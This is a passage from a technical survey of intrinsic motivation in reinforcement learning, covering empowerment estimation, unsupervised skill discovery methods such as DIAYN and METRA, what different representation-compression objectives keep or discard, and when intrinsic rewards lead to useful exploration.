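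The television shows what kind of noise empowerment ignores. A picture that changes at random adds 3 bits to both entropies in the formula, so it cancels. If pressing a button brings up a random picture and not pressing it leaves the old one, the agent controls only whether the picture changes, which is worth about 0.72 bits. But a remote control with one button for each of the eight pictures is worth 3 bits, more than the junction with four exits. Unless the encoder discards the picture, an agent rewarded for empowerment would rather hold the remote control than stand at the junction. (A later section covers a proof that empowerment can favour uninformative behaviour.)

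### Why images make the capacity hard to estimate

Four actions give over a million ten-step sequences, and the agent would need to know the distribution of images that follows each one. It would then have to find the best ω for each state. Sampling does not solve the problem, because the number of samples needed for a lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for any distribution grows exponentially with the information.

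Several methods use a variational bound instead:

E(s) ≥ E[log q(A | s, S′) − log ω(A | s)]

The network q is an inverse model for a whole sequence of actions. The agent has to train q, ω and its policy together. A poorly trained q makes the bound too low, so a state where the agent has a lot of control can look like one where it has none.

### Linear control in a learned space

Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, avoid both sampling and the variational bound. They train an encoder so that the effect of actions takes a form whose capacity has a known solution. The encoder maps an observation to a representation z_t, and a second network maps the next k actions to a single list of 32 numbers, b_t. A third network turns z_t into a matrix G(z_t), and the model of the environment is

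z_{t+k} = G(z_t) b_t + η

where η is Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 in every feature. The outcome is linear in the encoded actions, but the matrix can depend on the starting state in any way the network can learn. The same push can therefore have different effects on a hanging pendulum and an upright one.

The training data come from random actions and random starting positions. The loss penalises errors in the reconstructed current image, the reconstructed action sequence, the predicted later representation, and the image decoded from that prediction. Because the noise has a fixed variance, doubling the scale of the representation would make the agent look more powerful without changing its abilities. Two further penalties therefore keep the average squared size of the features in z_t and b_t near 1.

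#### Computing the capacity

The matrix G stretches some directions of b_t more than others. Its singular values σ_i measure how much. The agent has a limited total signal power P, which it can divide among the directions, and the capacity of such a channel is

C = max ½ Σ log₂(1 + σ_i² p_i), with Σ p_i = P

The solution is p_i = max(ν − 1/σ_i², 0), with ν chosen so that the powers add up to P. The algorithm is called water-filling because the power can be pictured as water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor, which is lowest for the strongest directions. For singular values of 2 and 1 and a total power of 1, the best split is 0.875 and 0.125, which gives 1.17 bits, compared with 1.08 for an equal split. Zhao and colleagues print the formula with σ_i instead of σ_i², which would give different values for the same matrix.

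This calculation is fast, but it gives the capacity of the model rather than of the environment. In particular, the model's fixed noise can't capture outcomes that are less certain in some places than in others. Suppose a push moves the agent by the same average amount on dry ground and on ice, but the result is much less certain on ice. True empowerment is lower on ice, but the model can assign both places the same matrix and the same capacity.

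The representation also compresses little. It uses 1,024 features for a pendulum, although two numbers, angle and speed, describe the pendulum's state completely. Its main purpose is to make the effects of actions linear, and the reconstruction loss encourages it to keep everything in the image.

#### Control without a task

In the main experiment, the agent saw a pendulum only as pairs of consecutive 64 × 64 images. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to gain energy. Trained by a standard learning algorithm with empowerment as the only reward, the agent swung the pendulum up and balanced it at the top. Empowerment is highest there because gravity helps the agent reach states on either side. The map of estimated empowerment over angles and speeds resembled one computed from the pendulum's known equations, though the comparison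 was only visual.

A second experiment added empowerment to an extrinsic reward for reaching a goal. A ball could pass through a narrow tunnel close to the goal or a wider one further away. Empowerment was lower inside the tunnels and in corners because walls block some movements there. As the researchers raised the weight on empowerment, the agent increasingly took the longer route through the wider tunnel. They interpret this as caution, since an agent with many options can more easily avoid a bad outcome.

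*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu et al., 2020) compared a later version, Latent-GCE, with two variational methods. All three kept a ball near the centre of a box, but only Latent-GCE consistently stabilised the pendulum. Its empowerment estimates also varied less across ten runs. Latent-GCE kept a simulated hopping robot upright, and it balanced a pole on a moving cart about as close to vertical as agents rewarded directly for balancing did.

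These tasks suit empowerment because the position that gives the agent the most options is also the one a designer would want it to reach. They provide little evidence about how empowerment performs in environments where those positions differ, and none of them contains anything like a television.

### From action sequences to skills

Skill discovery applies the same idea to longer behaviour. A skill is a way of acting that the agent selects with a label u at the start of an episode and follows until the end. The agent tries to make its skills lead to different states, so that the choice of skill carries information about where the agent ends up.

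Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced the best-known method, DIAYN. At the start of each episode it draws a skill at random from a fixed distribution p(u). A discriminator network q(u | s) learns to guess the skill from each state the agent visits, and the agent earns

r_int = log q(u | s) − log p(u)

With four equally likely skills, the agent receives 2 bits when the discriminator assigns the right skill a probability of 1, 1 bit when it assigns ½, and 0 bits when it assigns ¼, which is chance. The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore interpret DIAYN as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are whole skills.

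DIAYN keeps p(u), the probability of choosing each skill, fixed so that all skills keep getting training. An earlier method, variational intrinsic control, learned p(u) too. It chose the most distinctive skills more and more often, so the others got little training and only a handful remained in use. DIAYN also evaluates every state instead of only the last, and rewards randomness in the actions.

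Trained with DIAYN and no extrinsic reward, a simulated two-legged body learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips. A four-legged body called Ant learned to jump and to walk along curves, but never in a straight line.

### The trivial-skill objection

The discriminator needs only a detectable difference between skills, however small. Suppose Ant has four skills, each of which lifts a different leg slightly and then stays still. If the representation includes precise joint angles, the discriminator can identify the skill every time, and the agent earns the full 2 bits per step. Four skills that walk in different directions can't earn more, and they are harder to learn. If the representation contains only Ant's location, the four poses look identical and earn nothing, so the agent has to move to earn a reward.

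Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledged that a slight difference in states can be enough to tell skills apart. They relied on the reward for random actions to prevent this, reasoning that a skill can act randomly and still be recognisable only if its states are far from those of other skills. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found this insufficient. When they trained DIAYN on Ant with continuous skill labels, it learned only to hold different postures. They attribute this to the objective, because mutual information stays the same under any invertible rescaling of the states, even one that makes every movement a thousand times smaller.

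One fix is to give the discriminator only Ant's horizontal position. This produces walking, but someone has to choose the relevant variables, and the agent then has no reason to learn skills such as flips.

### Rewarding distance

The 2022 paper's own method, LSD, replaces the discriminator with an encoder φ and rewards movement through the learned space in the direction of the skill u:

r_int = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · u

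When the rewards are summed over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving (φ(s_T) − φ(s_0)) · u. The encoder could increase this sum without limit by scaling up its outputs, so training constrains it to satisfy ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y. If the skill vector u has length 1, a pose that changes the state by 0.1 earns at most 0.1, while walking a distance of 10 can earn up to 10.

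LSD's skills covered more ground on Ant and a humanoid than those of any method it was compared with, including methods given hand-chosen variables. A version with 16 separate skills learned five ways for Ant to travel, six to rotate, two to flip and three to pose. But the constraint depends on distances between raw states. These distances may mean little for camera images, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, because changing the picture on a television can alter more pixels than crossing a room.

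*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) keeps the reward but measures distance as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. The constraint becomes ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for any two states one step apart. A posture five steps away can earn at most 5, while a place 100 steps away can earn up to 100. Eight television pictures that are all one button press apart would give the agent very little distance to cover.

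METRA compresses heavily, using only two features for Ant and the humanoid and four for a quadruped. With so few features, the encoder has to keep the differences that take longest to traverse, usually those in location rather than leg position. The objective is a Wasserstein version of mutual information, which depends on how far apart outcomes are as well as whether they can be distinguished.

In tests against 11 earlier methods, only METRA learned varied ways of moving the quadruped and the humanoid from images. The floor was coloured so that the images showed the agent's location, the most important variable. METRA also assumes that going from one state to another takes about as long as going back, and it was not tested on Atari games or in partly hidden environments.

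### Is distance really an alternative to mutual information?

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that mutual information can explain most of METRA's success. They show that METRA's encoder loss approximates a contrastive lower bound on the information between skills and transitions. They also point out that METRA enforces its constraint only on average. In a trained Ant agent, the mean squared distance between successive representations was 0.9884, but individual steps exceeded 1, so the limit of 5 for a nearby posture is not strict in practice.

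Contrastive successor features (CSF) trains the encoder with the contrastive bound directly and uses the same reward as METRA. It performed about as well as METRA on most of six control tasks, with ten runs each. This is good evidence that the Wasserstein derivation is not essential.

The contrastive bound has one part that aligns each movement with its own skill and another that penalises alignment with skills in general. CSF uses only the first part as its reward. When Zheng and colleagues used the full bound as the reward, CSF failed to discover skills on Ant. They interpret the reduced reward as an information bottleneck, which subtracts the information that φ(s′) − φ(s) retains about the transition. Replacing the inner product with other ways of scoring a movement against a skill also ruined performance. All of these scores can provide bounds on mutual information, so the geometry of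 the representation seems to matter as well as the amount of information.

### Choosing which differences matter

Researchers now mostly accept that mutual information alone does not produce useful skills. *COLLIE* (2026) repeats the objection that mutual information objectives can lead to static behaviour, and *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) lists distances based on time, controllability and language as alternatives. These distances differ in which behaviours they count as far apart.

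Other methods supply that judgement from outside:

- *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) adjusts the skill reward using scores from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text.
- *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) first trains its encoder on recorded reference motions, then learns to imitate them and discover new skills in parallel.
- *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) rewards skills that change chosen state variables while disturbing the others as little as possible.

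A suitable choice of score, motion or variable would give little reward to a skill that waves a leg, but the reward would lose some of its independence from human goals. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses competitive games to produce useful behaviour and mutual information to organise that behaviour into a small set of skills that a person can select.

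*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) drops the separate task-free phase. Its agent, Wayfarer, learns its representation and skills while pursuing the task, so the task influences which experiences Wayfarer learns from.

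## What does each compression method assume matters in an observation?

A lossy encoder maps some different observations to the same representation. Suppose it merges observations x₁ and x₂, and a later task rewards the agent for pressing the left button at x₁ and the right button at x₂. An agent that acts only on the current representation cannot know which button to press. We can construct a task like this for any encoder that discards information, so no lossy representation works for every possible task. The choice of training objective therefore determines which tasks the agent will do worse on, and designers usually make that choice before anyone has specified a task.

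The target matters more here than the penalty on retained bits. On the CausalVerse benchmark, Li and colleagues found that the value of adding structural constraints to a representation depended strongly on the target and loss used with them.

### Reconstruction: what fills the image

An autoencoder's loss usually sums the error over pixels, so a feature matters in proportion to the area it covers and how strongly it varies. In an 84-by-84-pixel image, a television that fills a quarter of the view covers 1,764 pixels, while a ball might cover 8. If each wrong pixel adds about the same error, failing to encode the television increases the loss about 220 times as much as failing to encode the ball. An encoder with limited capacity will therefore prioritize the television, even if the only task is to hit the ball.

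*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument in terms of entropy: an autoencoder would memorise irrelevant high-entropy noise rather than relevant low-entropy information. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) reports a version of this on a real robot arm that moved between nine positions, with a television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys also in view. The autoencoder merged arm positions that looked alike, although the agent needed to distinguish them to plan its movements.

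### Augmentation: what survives the alterations

Contrastive learning often pairs two altered copies of the same image, as APT does with random shifts and recolouring. The encoder is trained to match copies of the same image, which favours features that the alterations leave intact, whether or not those features last beyond the current frame.

In the room-and-television example, two copies of one frame share both the room and the television picture, 5 bits in all. The picture changes in the next frame, but that frame is not part of the comparison. This pairing therefore favors an encoder that keeps the random picture, unless the alterations obscure it.

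Augmentations can also remove useful information. If recolouring often turns red into blue, the encoder learns to ignore the difference, and an agent that later has to choose a red key over a blue one won't be able to tell them apart. The designer has more direct control over what the encoder ignores than with other objectives, but has to guess in advance which changes will never matter.

### Prediction: what lasts

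The predictive bottleneck discards the television picture because the picture changes randomly at every step. The table compares the scores when the picture instead persists, so the next observation shows the same room and picture. Lower scores are better.

| What Z keeps | Picture changes at every step | Picture persists |
|---|---|---|
| Room and picture | −2 + 5β | −5 + 5β |
| Room only | −2 + 2β | −2 + 2β |
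| Picture only | 3β | −3 + 3β |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

With a persistent picture, no value of β makes the bottleneck keep only the room. When β is below 1, keeping everything gets the best (lowest) score. At β = 0.5, for example, it scores −2.5, against −1 for keeping the room alone. At β = 1 all four encoders tie, and above 1 the best choice is to keep nothing. The picture is as useless as before, but it is now predictable, which is all this objective measures.

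Between these extremes, β determines how persistent a feature must be to be worth keeping. Suppose the picture stays the same half the time and otherwise changes to one of the eight at random. The current picture then provides about 0.78 bits of information about the next one and takes 3 bits to encode, so keeping the whole picture is better than keeping only the room if β is below about 0.26.

The bottleneck can also make the opposite error and discard information that matters only at the current step. If the television showed eight random door codes instead of eight random pictures, with a new code at every step, the probabilities would be the same, so the bottleneck would discard the code. If a later task rewarded the agent for typing the code currently on the screen, an agent that sees only the room would be right one time in eight. No value of β would make the bottleneck keep the codes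 but discard the pictures, because its objective depends only on their probabilities, which are identical.

An objective that takes the action into account can sometimes lead the encoder to keep the code. Suppose typing the right code opens a door that the agent can see at the next step. If the agent types at random, the code and the action together provide about 0.54 bits of information about whether the door will open. Keeping the whole code is then worthwhile if β is below about 0.18. If the encoder predicts from the observation alone, the code doesn't help, because the door opens one time in eight whichever code is on the screen.

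A code that appears once at the entrance and is needed at a door ten steps later is harder to preserve. It doesn't help predict the next observation, even if the encoder also receives the action as input. The encoder would learn to keep the code only if its prediction target reached as far ahead as the door, and the agent would also need a memory.

### Inverse models: what actions change at once

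An inverse model needs only enough information to identify the agent's last action. Suppose nine rooms form a ring and the agent can move one room clockwise or anticlockwise. If the encoder labels the rooms 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, the inverse model can still identify every action, because clockwise moves add 1 to the label and anticlockwise moves subtract 1, wrapping around between 2 and 0. The encoder can therefore discard half of the log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits that specify the room.

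A one-step inverse model can fail to distinguish observations even when they differ in features that the agent fully controls. Efroni and colleagues prove that the model may merge any two observations that never follow the same earlier observation, because no training example requires it to tell them apart. On Lamb and colleagues' robot arm, the one-step model merged three distant positions, as their theory predicted.

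An inverse model can also leave out anything the agent does not influence, even when a task depends on it. Rakelly (2022), in *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control?*, gives the example of a car at a traffic light. The car's movement reveals whether the agent chose to stop or go, so the model can predict the action perfectly without representing the colour of the light.

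An inverse model can also keep useless features, such as a television the agent controls with a remote, or features that merely accompany certain actions. If the agent's policy tends to turn left when a lamp flashes, the lamp helps to identify the action. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) points out that a multi-step inverse model remains vulnerable to distractors that vary together with features the agent influences. The paper's remedy is to choose actions at random, independently of whatever drives the distractor.

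### Value targets: what has already paid

Curiosity-Bottleneck and φ-EB use features that help to predict the return. Suppose the agent has received reward in one of four rooms and its returns from the other three have all been zero. The encoder can then merge those three rooms, which reduces the information about the room from 2 bits to about 0.81. If a new task places its goal in one of the merged rooms, the features no longer distinguish that room from the other two. If a lamp happened to be on whenever the agent received reward in the old task, the features may also still encode the lamp after it stops being useful.

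Bisimulation also defines relevance by reward. It merges two states if they give the same rewards and lead to the same merged groups with the same probabilities. Efroni and colleagues show that if the agent has never encountered a reward, a single group containing every state satisfies both conditions. The representation then doesn't distinguish between any states, at the time when the agent most needs help with exploration.

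Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, judge compression by the behaviour it allows. They apply rate distortion theory and measure distortion by the difference between an expert's actions and those of an agent that sees only the compressed states. Their objective is to minimise

H(Z) + β E[D_KL(π_E(a | s) ‖ π_Z(a | z))]

where π_E is the expert's policy, π_Z is the policy that acts on the compressed state z, and each state s has exactly one z. Here β multiplies the distortion, so a larger β preserves more detail. Abel and colleagues prove that a small divergence limits how much return the agent loses relative to the expert, though the bound becomes uninformative once the average divergence reaches ½.

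The test environment was a grid of four connected rooms, with an expert that usually takes the best route to the top right corner. With β = 0, the method generally merged all the cells into one state. As β increased, it kept more states and its policy performed more like the expert's. If the expert acts identically in two cells, the method can merge them without adding distortion, even if an agent with a different goal would have to act differently in each. The method's criterion of relevance is explicit, but applying it requires an expert that already has a task.

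### Which information is sufficient for control?

These cases show that each objective can fail, but not whether any is safe for a broad class of tasks. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) addresses this question. The paper calls a representation sufficient if it merges two states only when every action has the same optimal value in both. An objective is sufficient if every representation that maximises it is sufficient for every reward function under consideration.

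They compare three objectives:

- Forward information, I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t), measures how well the current representation and action predict the next representation.
- State-only information, I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t), leaves out the action.
- Inverse information, I(A_t; Z_{t+k} | Z_t), measures how well two representations identify the action taken at the earlier one.

Only forward information is sufficient for every reward that depends on the state alone. The proof uses the data processing inequality. If the representation Z and the action predict the next state as well as the full state and the action do, they also predict the return equally well, because later rewards depend on the present only through the next state. Two states with the same representation must therefore have the same values.

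#### A worked counterexample

A small environment shows why the action matters. It has four states, W, X, Y and Goal, and only Goal gives a reward. From W, going left leads to Y and going right leads to Goal. From X, the directions are reversed. From Y and Goal, one action leads to W and the other to X. The agent chooses actions at random while collecting data, so all four states are equally common.

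If we ignore the action, W and X have the same future, with a 50% chance of Y and a 50% chance of Goal. Merging them lowers the entropy of the next representation from 2 bits to 1.5, but it also lowers the remaining uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.5, so state-only information stays at 1 bit.

| Objective | W and X separate | W and X merged |
|---|---|---|
| State-only information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Forward information | 2 bits | 1 bit |

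State-only information allows the encoder to merge two states that require opposite actions, while forward information penalises merging them. Rakelly and colleagues give a counterexample with the same pattern, in which planning with the merged representation achieved half of the optimal return.

The traffic light is a counterexample for inverse information. If the car stops or goes at random, the action has 1 bit of entropy, and the car's movement reveals all of it, so the objective reaches its maximum of 1 bit even when the encoder ignores the colour. Requiring the representation to also predict the immediate reward does not solve the problem, because the reward while waiting may be the same at red and green, and the colour affects the reward only after the car moves.

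#### Assumptions and experiments

The proof assumes that the encoder receives the full state, that the data cover every state and action, and that training finds a true maximum. So it does not cover a camera that shows only part of the environment. It also excludes rewards that depend on the action. Rakelly and colleagues note that forward information can fail for such rewards, as in the door code example. The encoder may discard a variable that changes independently at every step, even if the reward for an action depends on it.

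The theorem's guarantee applies to encoders that maximise forward information, whereas the bottlenecks in earlier sections give up some of that information to save bits. An encoder that maximises forward information keeps a feature that takes 3 bits to encode and provides 0.54 bits of prediction, but a bottleneck with a large penalty drops it. The theorem therefore supports prediction as a target but doesn't guarantee that a compressed predictive representation is sufficient.

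To test whether the theory matters in practice, Rakelly and colleagues trained encoders on 50,000 random steps from a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They froze the encoders and trained agents to play from the representations. The inverse encoder poorly represented the position of the fruit, which the agent cannot influence. Agents that used this encoder learned more slowly and ended with lower returns. In another version of the game, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. The agent could set the gripper with a single action, so the gripper's current position did not predict its later one, and the state-only encoder's representation predicted whether the gripper was open only about as well as chance.

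Forward information worked well in both versions, and its lead over the insufficient objectives widened when randomly placed circles filled the background. It also worked when the circles bounced predictably. However, Rakelly and colleagues warn that a more complex moving background could use up the encoder's capacity and leave no room for the fruit, which would be the persistent-picture problem in a network of limited size.

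### Input the agent cannot influence

Prediction keeps moving backgrounds because they are predictable. An objective based on the agent's influence could discard them without first learning how they move. Efroni and colleagues formalise this by dividing the environment's state into an endogenous part s, which the agent can affect, and an exogenous part e, which it cannot. The two parts evolve separately:

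p(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = p(s′ | s, a) p(e′ | e)

When an agent walks past a pond, its position is endogenous, and the ducks, ripples and sunlight are exogenous. HOMER, a contrastive method that learns to distinguish real transitions from false ones, can create a separate abstract state for every combination of agent and duck positions, because the ducks' positions help it tell whether a transition is real.

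#### Predicting actions over several steps

A multi-step inverse model predicts an earlier action from two observations that may be several steps apart. In the ring of nine rooms, if an agent starts in room 0 and is in room 3 three steps later, its first move must have been clockwise. If it is in room 6 instead, its first move must have been anticlockwise. To predict that move, the encoder has to distinguish rooms 3 and 6, which the labels 0, 1, 2 merge.

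Lamb and colleagues' method, AC-State, trains an encoder with the loss

L = −log q(a_t | z_t, z_{t+k}, k)

for randomly chosen intervals k. If the policy that collects the data ignores the exogenous part, the best possible prediction depends only on the endogenous parts of the two observations. The ducks have the same probability of being where they are whichever action the agent took, so they cancel from the calculation. But, as with one-step inverse models, the loss does not penalise keeping the whole image. AC-State therefore adds a bottleneck of Gaussian noise and discrete codes, to favour the smallest representation that still predicts the action.

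Lamb and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the smallest optimal encoder recovers the endogenous state exactly. The proof assumes a finite number of endogenous states, actions with deterministic effects, and a limit on how many steps it takes to get from any state to any other. The last condition rules out irreversible damage. The policy must also explore widely and ignore the exogenous input. An agent with an intrinsic reward may violate the requirement to ignore exogenous input if its policy responds to a distracting image.

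On the robot arm, AC-State recovered all nine positions. In another test, nine mazes appeared side by side, each with its own agent, and the encoder kept information about the maze of the agent whose actions it had to predict. When a third of the actions sent this agent back to the start, it failed to explore the maze by moving randomly, but it reached every part by planning routes to rarely visited codes.

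*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) qualifies the claim that multistep inverse prediction is enough. One of its proofs concerns a component of the controllable state that repeats in a fixed cycle. A model can also treat this component as part of the exogenous state.

#### Predicting whole paths

Efroni and colleagues' own algorithm, PPE, extends a list of action sequences one step at a time. It follows sequences chosen at random from the list and trains a classifier to predict from the final observation which sequence was followed. If the classifier always gives two sequences nearly equal probabilities, PPE treats them as leading to the same endogenous state and removes one. The number of episodes PPE needs grows with the number of endogenous states and actions but does not depend directly on how complicated the exogenous part is.

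The guarantee assumes a finite set of endogenous states that the agent can identify from its observations, nearly deterministic effects of actions, and a classifier flexible enough to represent the correct probabilities. It also relies on action sequences fixed in advance, because if the policy reacted to the ducks, their positions could help predict its actions.

In the combination lock used to test PPE, the agent chooses among ten actions at each step, and one wrong choice rules out the main reward. Random exogenous bits accompany the state. PPE solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. An agent with the RND bonus solved only those of 5 and 10 steps within 500,000 episodes, while a one-step inverse model, a bisimulation method and HOMER solved none. These results fit the theory closely, but the lock was designed to have the structure that the theory assumes.

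### How the error reaches the reward

When compression discards the difference between two places, a new place can look familiar. In the ring of rooms with three labels, an agent with a count bonus has seen every label after visiting three neighbouring rooms. When it enters a fourth room for the first time, it receives the bonus for a second visit. A reward based on distance to stored representations would be zero, and an empowerment reward would count at most three reachable rooms.

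Such an error can also reinforce itself. An agent that gets no reward for reaching a room goes there less often, so it collects fewer examples for training the encoder to recognise the room.

The effect of keeping a distractor depends more on the reward. Suppose each picture persists until the agent presses a button that selects the next one. With a count bonus, the agent has 32 combinations of room and picture to count instead of 4 rooms, and it can earn extra reward by changing the picture until it has seen them all often. A forward model's prediction error disappears sooner because the sequence of pictures is easy to learn. A reward based on code length continues to include the picture's 3 bits indefinitely.

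Efroni and colleagues consider wrongly merged states more harmful than duplicates, because in PPE a duplicate adds one more sequence to follow, while a wrong merger can make the algorithm miss part of the environment. This may not hold for an agent that maximises an intrinsic reward. If the distractor can produce new images without limit, duplicates can hold the agent's attention indefinitely, which is the noisy-TV problem.

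The table lists the typical errors of each objective and what they do to a novelty reward.

| Objective | Target | Tends to keep | Can lose | Effect on a novelty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Current image | Large, variable areas | Small objects | Background changes pay, a moving ball may not |
| Contrastive learning with augmentation | Altered copy of the same image | Anything the alterations leave intact | Anything they change, such as colour | Random pictures can pay, a key of a new colour does not |
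| Prediction | Next observation | Lasting or regular features | Information that appears once | New persistent pictures pay, new door codes do not |
| One-step inverse model | Action just taken | Immediate effects of actions | Traffic lights, differences between distant places | Unvisited places can look familiar |
| Multi-step inverse model with bottleneck | Earlier action, from observations several steps apart | Everything the agent can influence | Everything it cannot influence | Changing the channel can pay, a change of traffic light does not |
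| Value prediction | Extrinsic return | Whatever has accompanied reward | Places that have not paid | Differences between unrewarded places do not pay |
| Imitation of an expert | Expert's actions | Differences the expert responds to | Differences that matter for other goals | Places where the expert acts alike share one count |

### Can any criterion be general enough?

One reply to these failures is that nothing in an observation is relevant until someone chooses a target. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) defends this view, arguing that observers can use an observation for inference only in relation to something they are trying to estimate, and that different observers can reasonably estimate different things. The argument is conceptual and mostly concerns disagreement between people, but the two-button example supports the same conclusion for encoders, since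 merging any observations harms some task.

Defenders of prediction can answer that an encoder need not serve every conceivable task. Rakelly and colleagues' theorem covers every reward that depends on the state, including rewards for reaching any location or arranging objects in any way. But the encoder must retain all predictable information, even when it is irrelevant. They conjecture that no general objective can guarantee sufficiency with less information than the smallest representation that maximises forward information. If they are right, an encoder that discards persistent pictures must give up some tasks. Prediction is then close to a general criterion, but it may compress too little to keep distractions out of an intrinsic reward.

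Keeping only what the agent can control discards more information and covers fewer tasks. It fails for the falling fruit and the traffic light if the agent has to act on the compressed representation. An intrinsic reward can be computed from less information because it serves to bring the agent to varied situations, and the policy can still act on the full image. Efroni and colleagues prove that, when the endogenous and exogenous parts of the state evolve separately, policies that reach every endogenous state also provide enough coverage to learn tasks whose reward depends on the exogenous part. For example, an agent that has learned to reach the junction will see the light at both red and green without being rewarded for looking at it.

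Influence is therefore a better criterion for an exploration reward than for a policy's input, at least where the separation holds. The separation fails if the ducks approach when the agent offers food, or if the light stops the traffic that blocks the agent's way. The ducks and the light are then endogenous by definition, and an encoder has to keep them even though the agent may not affect them until it has explored further.

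## Do these rewards produce experience that helps with later tasks?

An intrinsic reward can fail to prepare an agent for later tasks in two ways. The behaviour that earns the most reward may produce uninformative experience, or the agent may learn too little from informative experience. A proof can show whether the best policy for a given reward explores well in a given environment, but only experiments can show whether trained agents then do better on tasks they didn't know about.

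### Comparing policies by what their histories can reproduce

The preprint *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) compares policies by the evidence they collect. The agent doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in, where a world is a complete rule for how the environment responds to actions. Running a policy for some number of steps produces a history of actions and observations.

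Suppose someone wants to turn a history collected by policy A into one that policy B might have collected in the same world. They can process A's history in any way, including with random numbers, but they don't know which world it came from. The error is the total variation distance between the reproduced histories and B's real ones, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. It is measured in the world where this distance is largest, using the procedure that makes that worst-case distance as small as possible.

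Policy A is at least as good as policy B if long enough histories from A can reproduce B's histories of any fixed length with arbitrarily small error. A is strictly better if the reverse is impossible.

A classical result about decisions connects this comparison to later tasks. If a later choice has payoffs between 0 and 1, using the reproduction instead of a real history from B lowers the best expected payoff by at most the error. Experience from a strictly better policy is therefore at least as useful for such a choice as experience from B.

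### The alarm environment

Viteri and colleagues apply the comparison to a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent's first action permanently selects one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and its display then stays blank. In play mode, the machine gives no report, but its display shows one of two digits, which the agent selects with buttons, in one of two colours, which the machine picks at random. Steps alternate between the display and the alarm, and the agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

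An agent that inspected can simulate the history of one that played with the display. It copies the alarm observations, fills in the digits the other policy would have selected, and tosses a coin for each colour. It can do this because it knows how the display works in every possible world, so it lost no information by leaving the display off.

An agent that played cannot reproduce the inspection report, because the alarm may still ring later however long it has been silent. The agent can only guess, which gives an error of 1/2. A policy that inspects with probability s has an error of (1 − s)/2, so always inspecting is strictly best.

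Three kinds of reward nevertheless favour play:

| Reward | Inspection mode | Play mode |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, total over 100 steps | 18.6 to 20.4 | Just over 30 |
| Surprisal, per display step | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Empowerment, per display step | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The count bonus is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has already made the same observation. After inspection, almost every observation is the same blank or silence, so the bonus shrinks quickly. The active display produces more varied observations, so the count for each one grows more slowly. Viteri and colleagues prove that when the bonus is summed over 64 or more steps, every policy that maximizes the total skips inspection. Over infinitely many steps, every policy has an infinite total and an average of zero per step, so the bonus no longer distinguishes between policies.

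Surprisal stands for prediction error here. The agent forecasts as well as possible, but it cannot predict a random colour, so the display gives a reward of 1 bit each time. This reward favours play for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

Empowerment excludes the random colour but includes the agent's choice of digit, which adds 1 bit. Inspection turns the display off and removes that choice. The display is therefore like a television with a remote control, and the agent can keep it on only by forgoing inspection and the one useful piece of information it provides.

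These rewards use raw observations. An encoder that discarded the display would remove the incentive to play. But an encoder trained only to predict the next observation would also discard the inspection report, as it would a door code that appears once.

Viteri and colleagues examine rewards defined on states in separate small environments. In one, the agent can either test an unknown rule, which always sends it to the same one of two rooms, or move to a room at random. It then stays in that room. Moving at random makes the two rooms equally likely, which maximises the entropy of visited states, but the agent learns nothing about the rule. In another, every optimal set of DIAYN skills takes the informative action at most half the time, even though the skills are perfectly distinguishable.

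### Where rewards for changing beliefs fail

Information gain does better in the alarm environment. It favours inspection whenever the agent adds up rewards over a finite number of steps or uses a discount factor below 1, but not when the agent adds up undiscounted rewards forever.

The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on. The entropy of this belief is 2 bits. An agent that inspects gains 1 bit immediately and eventually gains the other by watching the alarm. An agent that plays also gains 2 bits on average, because a long silence makes it nearly certain that the alarm will never ring. The average total is therefore the same for every policy, but it doesn't show that the playing agent's error is still 1/2 in worlds where the alarm rings very late.

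Other measures of belief change can favour less information even in a small, finite environment. Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, described by four bits. The agent can learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The table gives the undiscounted totals:

| Measure of belief change | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
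| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger distance | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3.00 |

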